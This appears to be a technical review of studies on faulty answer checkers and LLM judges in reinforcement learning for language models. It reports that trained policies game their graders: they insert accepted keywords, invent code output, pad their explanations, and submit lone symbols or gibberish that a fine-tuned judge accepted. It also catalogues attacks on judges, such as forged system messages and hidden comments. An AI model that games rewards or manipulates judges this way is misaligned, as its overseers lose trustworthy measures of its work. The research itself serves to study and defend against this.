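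When Lyu used the second extractor for both models, the average gain across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the apparent gain came from the format. The share was 77% when language models read the responses in place of the extractor. It was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box, so a clear instruction doesn't solve the problem. The 82% covers only comparisons with a clear gain, and including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%. Lyu also chose the extractors for these benchmarks, so the result doesn't mean that 82% of any published gain is false.

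On ordinary mathematics questions, both the base and trained models boxed nearly all their answers, and Lyu found almost no format gain with extractors that read boxes. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which trains models while limiting the influence of any single prompt, did find a format gain on MATH. Training improved on the base model's score by 2.51 points when only boxed answers counted and by 1.25 points when the extractor also accepted plain-text answers. The entire difference between the two gains came from the 668 of 4,499 problems on which the base model hadn't used a box.

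The effect also depends on the model. Lyu found almost no format gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different method, because the base model already boxed its answers when prompted and the trained model rarely did so without a prompt. Developers can test their own models for the effect by scoring saved responses with a second extractor, which requires no new training and runs on an ordinary processor.

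## Arithmetic training with deliberate errors in the checker

Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal sums and added errors to an exact checker one at a time, to find out what a policy learns from a checker's errors over hundreds of training steps. Rescoring saved responses shows only which answers a checker scores incorrectly.

### The planted errors and their effects

The sums come from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates puzzles. Each sum has three to six terms, and the policy never trains on the same one twice. The policy puts its answer in a box, and the exact checker compares it with the correct total.

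Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with the exact checker. In the other runs, a faulty checker supplied the reward, while the exact checker recorded the true reward of the same rollouts. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training, with 16 attempts at each.

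| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers if the response sets a formula on its own line in LaTeX | 85.2% | 93.0% |
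| Rejects correct answers if it doesn't | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% with less random sampling, so the runs that ended between 64% and 69% added less skill than the first row suggests.

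Egashira and colleagues call the effect of random errors and systematic false negatives a delay, meaning that the policy learns more slowly but ends at a similar level. This fits the Qwen runs well but fits OLMo less well, since OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. More training might have closed that gap, but 500 steps are too few to tell.

When the checker rejected one style of formula, the policy first dropped that style and then learned the sums. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of the correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words until the language-detection program no longer classified its text as English. Accuracy then rose in both models, though later than usual. So a policy can also learn strange habits from false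 negatives, although it still has to get the sum right to earn a reward. If the checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't work around it and learns nothing in that subject.

When the checker accepted near misses, the true reward rose and then plateaued well below the level reached with an exact checker. When the correct answer is 79.637, a tolerance of 10% allows an error of about 7.96. The policy soon got within the tolerance almost every time, and by about step 50 the false positive rate was nearly 1. Nearly every group then consisted of four accepted rollouts and so gave no gradient.

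A stricter checker didn't necessarily help. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to the one-sided reward pushing the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Much smaller tolerances can also do harm. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got worse under every tolerance tested except 1 in 10,000, where its accuracy leveled off. Xin's cascade accepted 10,001 for 10,000 at that same tolerance. A checker using it would also accept 79.630 for 79.637, so a tolerance that is safe for most counting problems can stop a policy from learning exact decimals.

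The two keywords had very different effects. With "Certainly", the policy began its response with the word and usually still calculated properly, so accuracy leveled off. With "python", it wrote code, made up the output and stopped calculating, and accuracy collapsed. These patterns recurred with three random seeds, two other variants of GRPO, and a shorter run of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

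### Why random errors mostly slow learning

A short calculation explains the random-error runs. Let a be the share of rollouts that are correct, which is also the average true reward. A correct rollout earns 1 unless the grader wrongly rejects it, and a wrong rollout earns 1 only if the grader wrongly accepts it. With FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the average training reward is:

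expected reward = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Collecting the terms that contain a gives:

expected reward = FPR + J × a, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, J is 0.65. When 40% of the rollouts are correct, the expected reward is 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.36. If the policy improves to 60%, the expected reward rises to 0.49, so a 0.20 gain in accuracy raises the reward by only 0.13. The constant 0.10 doesn't affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

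In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated how grader errors affect GRPO. On average, a correct rollout's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the difference is 0.65 / 0.48 = 1.35, compared with 2.04 for a perfect grader, so training still favors correct rollouts but only about two thirds as strongly. If J is 0, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, it favors wrong answers.

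All this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, which isn't true of exploitable errors. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts are correct, and ten of the 80 wrong ones contain a keyword that the grader always accepts. The false positive rate is 12.5% and J is 0.875, so the formula predicts nearly normal learning. But every rollout with the keyword earns the reward, compared with 20 of the other 90, so training makes the keyword more common. Once every rollout contains it, the false positive rate is 100% and J is 0. The equation for the average reward still holds at each step, but the J measured before training no longer describes the grader.

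### Which keywords do the most damage

To explain why "Certainly" was less harmful than "python", Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They take all the rollouts that contain the trigger and average the advantages that an exact checker would have given them:

conditional advantage = sum of exact advantages of rollouts with the trigger / number of such rollouts

A positive conditional advantage means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. Suppose one rollout in a group of four is correct. If the trigger appears in that rollout and in one wrong rollout, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong rollouts, the value is −0.58.

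They then tested about 60 three-word phrases, each as the trigger in a separate OLMo run of up to 300 steps. They chose phrases that the untrained model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that the checker always accepted | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
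| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus because the policy could use them while adding correctly. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was almost as poor a sign of correctness but half as common. The policy learned to calculate without that phrase, so the error did almost no harm.

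This explains the results well, but it's hard to use as a warning. Calculating the conditional advantage requires an exact checker, which developers with a faulty one usually lack. The last two phrases also had nearly the same conditional advantage, so a modest difference in frequency seems to be why training succeeded with one and collapsed with the other.

An error that ruins training for one model can be harmless for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had no errors. Combining two errors made the outcome even less predictable. When the checker rejected English answers but accepted wrong ones containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and eventually learned the task, while OLMo collapsed completely under the same rules.

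Triggers that are difficult to produce on purpose did less damage. When the checker accepted wrong answers only if the response's length fell in a certain range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and learning was merely slower. Accepting the trigger only some of the time also reduced the damage. With 80% acceptance, the "python" error delayed learning substantially but no longer caused a complete collapse, and with 50% acceptance the policy didn't exploit it. Correct answers still earned the reward every time, which probably made calculating the better strategy.

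### What occasional exact checks repaired

An exact check is sometimes possible but impractical to run on every rollout. Egashira and colleagues therefore tried the exact checker on only some steps. When they used it on one step in ten, the plateaus mostly disappeared and the policy learned the sums, though more slowly. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, but not when every second step was exact.

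In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but also learned to calculate correctly. Once every rollout contains the trigger, the policy learns only from the exact steps. If one step in ten is exact, a 500-step run has only 50 of them. The repair works, but most of the rollouts graded by the faulty checker are wasted.

### Do the studies of noisy rewards contradict each other?

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random, used no KL penalty and averaged five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

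| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that noise with a positive J changes only the rate of learning and not its final result. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The theory itself predicts a different final result when there is a KL penalty, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to where it started.

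The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives are worse than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors should disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts faster learning without false negatives, the opposite of what they found. Their formula for the advantages explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of incorrect ones by 1.56 when the errors are false negatives and by 0.68 when they are false positives, because GRPO amplifies rare rewards. In groups of eight, the size they used, these two gaps are closer together, but the gap is still larger with false negatives.

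By the same formula, false negatives do more damage than false positives once the policy solves more than half of its questions. This could explain a result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), that false negatives were more damaging. Their study used GSM8K's grade-school problems, many of which a policy may solve from the start. Gupta and Joshi leave open a disagreement over whether developers should maximize precision or J. The answer may depend on how hard the questions are, at least for random errors.

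Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that training tolerated a lot of noise in the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, they reversed the rewards for whole questions, so that on a selected question every wrong answer was rewarded and no correct answer was. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. If the reversals are treated as random errors, J is 0.2.

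Random rewards can raise some Qwen models' MATH-500 scores, but the signal remaining at 40% seems to have mattered here, because the model didn't learn when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero. Not every model tolerates this much error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reached a similarly reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups in a programming task kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by more, between 3.0 and 4.7 points, possibly because flipping a whole group reverses its advantages but leaves the other groups intact, while scattered flips distort many groups. Their results with real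 graders were less reassuring, since training with a 4-billion-parameter model as the grader reached a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter grader.

Zhu and Kang claim the opposite in their title, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that a model had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Such errors are systematic, because the grader consistently rewards a mistake that the policy is likely to make, but they aren't exploitable.

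A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is no larger than the losses that Plesner and colleagues consider tolerable, so the papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. Surprisingly, training with only wrong references lowered performance by just 9.8 points. A grader that never accepts a correct answer has a J of zero or less, so under the theory the models should have learned nothing or collapsed. The loss was small partly because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. The models may also have had skills that almost any reward would bring out, as in Shao and colleagues' runs with incorrect labels.

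Gupta and Joshi attribute the differences between these studies to the kind of error. Random errors mostly delay learning, systematic errors that the policy can't trigger gradually lower accuracy, and exploitable errors cause plateaus or collapse. Within each kind, the error rate determines how much performance is lost. This fits the direction of most results, but the boundaries are less clear than the summary suggests. In El Mansouri's study, which they cite, purely random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

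### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know how often their grader errs can try to reverse the effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do it. The first, called backward correction, solves the J formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted response gets +1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct responses average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0, which are the rewards a perfect grader would give.

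Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction because its normalization removes any uniform shift or scaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly instead of GRPO's advantages.

The second method, forward correction, needs only the false negative rate. It weights accepted responses by that rate (+0.2 in the example) and rejected responses by that rate minus 1 (−0.8). Correct responses then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so training works by making wrong responses less likely. Because this method never divides by J, it is more stable when J is small or the estimated rates are off.

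In the hardest test, the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training without a correction. Backward correction raised the average to 31.2% and forward correction to 31.9%.

The uncorrected result is hard to reconcile with Rad and colleagues' theory, because the policy got worse even though J was at least 0.35. The size of the improvement from the correction is also hard to interpret, because Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, and the corrected runs also skip GRPO's normalization. A fair comparison would include an uncorrected run without that normalization and with its own tuned learning rate.

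Gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimated the checker's false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers. Forward correction then beat the rule alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models.

Neither method helps when the errors follow a pattern that the rates don't capture. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even with the true noise rate, and that only rechecking the references worked. They found no test of either method against exploitable false positives. Once a policy has fully exploited its grader, the grader accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information to recover. Backward correction can't work then, because J is 0 and the formula divides by it.

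### Checkers outside arithmetic

Unit tests can have false positives that a policy never learns to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow over 800 steps. The policy presumably had no general way to write wrong programs that those tests would miss.

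*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026) describes a fault in a checker that models could exploit. The task is to find a logical rule that explains why some examples have a certain label and others don't, but the checker tests only whether the proposed rule assigns the right labels to the given examples. For example, if objects 1, 3 and 4 are positive because they are red, the checker would accept "red objects are positive", but it would also accept "objects 1, 3 and 4 are positive", which just repeats the data.

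Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained with RLVR listed labels in this way on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a separate training run, the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250 and differed by 3.5 points on a ten-point scale by step 500. The checker was a fixed program that computed exactly what its designers had specified, so the fault was in the specification. An "isomorphic" checker kept the two rewards close together. It presumably tests the rule on an equivalent problem with the objects renamed, where a list of the old names fails.

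Arunkumar and colleagues compared the widest range of faults on a single task. Their task involves a gate, a short program that allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The policy must state the gate's decision and cite the features responsible for it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a program can compute exactly which features matter in each case. The true reward is the F1 score of the cited features (which combines precision and recall), minus penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length.

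They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with seven kinds of degraded grader. Before training, they measured each grader's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the last column has two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Grader | What it gets wrong | Selection error | Final true reward |
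|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the cited features | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalize irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
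| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated gate | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Has a model identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency grader, the policy learned to cite almost every feature. One late response cited eight features where three determined the decision. Those eight were enough to determine it, so the response met the grader's criterion, but a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1 give an F1 score of only 0.55. The recall-only grader led to the same padding for a similar reason.

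With the outcome-only grader, nearly every rollout stated the right decision from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps had no gradient and the explanations didn't improve. The outdated gate did no measurable harm. It often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO mostly uses the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues emphasize that optimistic graders, which score explanations too highly, are the dangerous ones. The final rewards support this less clearly than the title suggests, because 15% noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency grader. The noise also left the policy below its starting point, so it did more than delay learning. A misread feature changes the F1 score by different amounts depending on how many features the response cites, so this noise may not be random in the sense that the J formula requires. The case against optimistic graders rests on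 a fit that divides the damage by both the selection error and the share of steps with a gradient. By that measure, optimistic graders did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The researchers made this fit after seeing the training results.

They then repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The sufficiency grader lowered the true reward in all ten new runs, by 0.017 to 0.096, and the drop was statistically clear in seven. The loss in the original runs was 0.218, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. A policy trained with this grader also still padded its answers on real access rules it had never seen. Its F1 score there, 0.779, was the highest of any version because citing nearly every feature scores well on those rules, but its precision was tied for the lowest.

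## A language model as second checker behind a rule

In mathematics, rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones because of notation. Several research groups have tried to fix this with a small language model that reviews only the answers the rule has rejected. But the model can accept wrong answers that the rule correctly rejected, and over hundreds of training steps the policy can learn to produce them.

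### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rules and language models first on saved responses and then in training. For the first test, they took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses per question, 8,000 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each response by comparing its answer with the reference answer. Two people independently labeled 1,000 responses, and GPT-4o nearly always agreed with them (Cohen's kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

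The table shows the recall of three checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the response-writing models. WebInstruct-Verified is a separate set of general-science questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
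| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on all the mathematics sets. Huang and colleagues highlight an average recall of 86%, but that figure matches only the Verl checker, which mostly compares strings. The two checkers that parse formulas miss about half as many correct answers as Verl does.

Recall also fell as the model writing the responses got stronger, probably because only strong models solve the hardest questions, whose answers tend to have complicated forms. In one example, the reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) and the response is n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In another, the reference is π/4 and the response is 45°.

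In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to have found a much worse problem. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 questions four times each, and collected the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected. Two language models rechecked these answers, and 38.5% were judged correct by both. A manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake.

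This is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract calls it a share of all the model's responses. The 87,000 wrongly rejected answers come from about a million responses, most of which the checker accepted, so it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. That is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

The errors can still harm training a lot on hard questions, where each correct rollout is valuable. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 hard questions with eight rollouts each. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked all eight rollouts wrong on about 50% of the questions, while the language models did so on only 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, the policy produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it.

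### Sending only the rejections to a model

In Huang and colleagues' hybrid grader, Math-Verify checks each answer first and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts. Otherwise, a language model compares the answer with the reference and determines the reward. Suppose the reference is π/4 and, in a group of four rollouts, one answers 45° and the other three are wrong. Math-Verify rejects all four, but the language model converts degrees to radians and accepts 45°, so the policy can learn from the group.

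The error rates of the combination follow from its two parts:

hybrid FNR = rule's FNR × judge's FNR on the answers the rule rejected

hybrid FPR = rule's FPR + (1 − rule's FPR) × judge's FPR on the answers the rule rejected

Adding a language model behind a rule can only lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, where a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used alone rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the model made errors at the same rates on answers the rule had rejected, the hybrid's false negative rate would fall to 1.7%, but its false positive rate would rise to 33.6%. J, the strength of the training signal under random errors, would drop from 0.90 to 0.65, making the hybrid a worse grader than the rule alone.

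Checking answers with a rule first saves computing time, but it doesn't protect against a judge that readily accepts wrong answers, because nearly every wrong answer still reaches the judge.

The judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness* were more careful. Huang and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge in training, a small reasoning model that had not been trained to grade. About 17 in every 100 answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct. The judge's measured precision and recall imply that it would recover about eight of these 17 and wrongly accept about four of the 83 wrong ones. Adding the judge to the rule raised overall recall from 93% to 96% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98%. Without the rule, the judge had a recall of only 76%, because it overthought easy comparisons.

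### What the second checker added in training

Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using 1,024 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. The table gives scores for the best checkpoint of each run. The first two columns of scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. General-verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the General-Reasoner developers fine-tuned as a judge. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the judge in the last row themselves.

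| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified, tested on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | | |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With their fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the untrained judge added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 (15.3 to 20.4) and Minerva Math (37.5 to 41.2). These appear to be single runs, and picking the checkpoint with the best test score favors lucky ones. The 3.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to seven of its 198 questions. But a hybrid beat the rule on all three training sets, which is stronger evidence than any single gain.

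Xu and colleagues report gains of a similar size. Their judge, TinyV, is a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on 159,000 labeled answers, half of them correct. Like the judges above, it checks only answers that the rule rejects, but it outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning first, which is probably the main reason it adds only 6% to training time. With TinyV, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

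Most of this gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues compiled because rules have trouble with their answers. Qwen2.5-7B's score on it rose by 10.0 points and the other model's by 6.4. Without this benchmark, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points, and the 1.6 comes mostly from about four AMC contest questions. The models were also trained on questions where Prime Verifier was known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical training set.

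However, Xu and colleagues graded the three ordinary benchmarks with Prime Verifier. Training with TinyV doesn't discourage a policy from using notations that Prime Verifier can't parse, so the policy's scores on these benchmarks may be too low.

### The fine-tuned judge that accepted gibberish

Huang and colleagues then trained the judge. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write several judgments for each response in a large set, kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

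In training on DeepScaleR, the reward from this judge jumped after about 450 steps. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also sampled 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o to score the policy's answers, as a stand-in for the true reward. GPT-4o's score had closely followed the training reward until the jump, but then it fell steeply, as did accuracy on the benchmarks.

The policy had stopped solving problems. Most of its exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. In one published example, the problem is 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 and the reference answer is 0.3. The policy's answer is a lone symbol, but the judge fills in the missing value from the reference. It describes the symbol as "a set containing a single element, which is 0.3" and treats that set as equivalent to the number. In another example, the judge copies out a string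 of gibberish and then labels it equivalent to 2,039,191.

The rule correctly rejected all of these answers, but the hybrid design then passed them to the language model, which accepted them.

Most of this does not show in the table of best checkpoints. The fine-tuned judge's score of 55.6 on DeepScaleR is slightly above the rule's 55.0, presumably because the best checkpoint came before the collapse. The damage is clearer on the other two training sets, where the rewards diverged after about 400 and 200 steps. On general science, the policy ended up no better than the untrained model.

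Using GPT-4o this way takes little compute, since it scores one sample per checkpoint, while the training grader scores 8,192 rollouts at every step. It is also safer than using GPT-4o as the reward, because the policy gets no feedback from it. The human labels that support its reliability came from ordinary responses, but a brace is so clearly not the answer to an arithmetic problem that recognizing the error doesn't require a careful audit.

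### Judges that give only a verdict

Huang and colleagues tested which judges have such weaknesses by replacing the answers to 471 DeepScaleR questions with 13 kinds of fake. These included single symbols, 1,000 random characters, hidden web-page comments, forged system messages, and explanations that merely assert the answer is correct. The table shows how often several judges accepted the fakes, and the judges' precision and recall on real answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

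| Judge | Reasons first | Precision, recall | Single symbols | Gibberish | Fake explanations | Average of 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 0.66, 0.54 | 3.4% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Yes | 0.67, 0.54 | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 0.68, 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned as a judge | Yes | 0.73, 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
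| General-verifier | Yes | 0.90, 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | No | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| xVerify-3B | No | 0.90, 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The two judges that output only a verdict accepted almost no fakes, although one has only half a billion parameters. Size helped the reasoning judges, but not reliably. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the fakes on average but 10% of the forged system messages, and the math version of the same size accepted 12% of the fakes on average.

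Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built the verdict-only judges in *xVerify* to score benchmarks, not to supply rewards. They collected answers from 19 language models, labeled them with GPT-4o and human annotators, and rewrote many of them in other notations, which gave 43,204 training examples. On their mathematics test questions, the smallest xVerify model was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify. Having GPT-4o reason before giving a verdict raised its accuracy on their test answers only from 96.4% to 97.0%, at about one and a half times the cost. On a set of less familiar questions, reasoning made it slightly less accurate.

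Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in robustness. First, a judge that reasons writes a long text before its verdict, and a strange answer can steer that text. In the example with the sum, the invented set containing 0.3 leads to the wrong verdict. A judge that outputs only a verdict writes no such text. Second, a judge trained only on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" learns mainly the difference between the two, while a model that learns to write whole arguments may pick up irrelevant cues, such as a confident style.

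Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate them. xVerify was also trained on different data, with much more variety in how answers were written. Among reasoning judges of about the same size, the average acceptance rate varies from 6.2% to 23.7%, so something besides reasoning matters a lot. A cleaner test would fine-tune one model on the same labels, with and without reasoning, and attack both versions. Xu and colleagues did train a reasoning version of TinyV, but they chose between it and the non-reasoning version based on speed.

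A training run with xVerify-3B behind Math-Verify gives better evidence, because training pushes a policy toward whatever weaknesses its judge has, including ones nobody thought to test. The run lasted 550 steps, about 100 past the point where the policy had begun to exploit the fine-tuned judge. At the seven reported checkpoints, the training reward exceeded GPT-4o's score by at most 0.004.

The xVerify run reached 21.7% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid with the untrained judge and 15.3% for the rule. Each figure averages 32 attempts at 30 questions, so the lead over the untrained judge is less than half a question on average. The xVerify run's score also fell from 18.6% to 16.2% between steps 300 and 400 before it recovered. The result supports xVerify as a safe choice of judge, but is weak evidence that it trains a better model than the untrained judge does.

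The untrained judge doesn't fit this account well. It accepted only somewhat fewer single symbols than its fine-tuned version (23.6% versus 29.5%) and twice as much gibberish, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to do so. But the same base model learned these tricks when trained against the fine-tuned judge. The difference may depend only on which odd answers the policy happened to produce and how consistently the judge rewarded them. If so, another run, or a longer one, could end differently.

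### When the answers are mathematical objects

The training sets above mostly have short answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studies graduate-level questions whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Such answers have many equivalent forms, which a rule may not recognize. For example, Math-Verify rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni.

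Principia VerifyBench compares graders on these questions using cases in which Math-Verify and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed. Two people each judged a sample of 100 cases that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted, and the benchmark keeps the 168 cases on which they agreed. Their verdict matched o3's in 94.05% of these cases and Math-Verify's in the other 5.95%. Because the benchmark contains only disagreements, the 5.95% doesn't measure how often Math-Verify is right in general.

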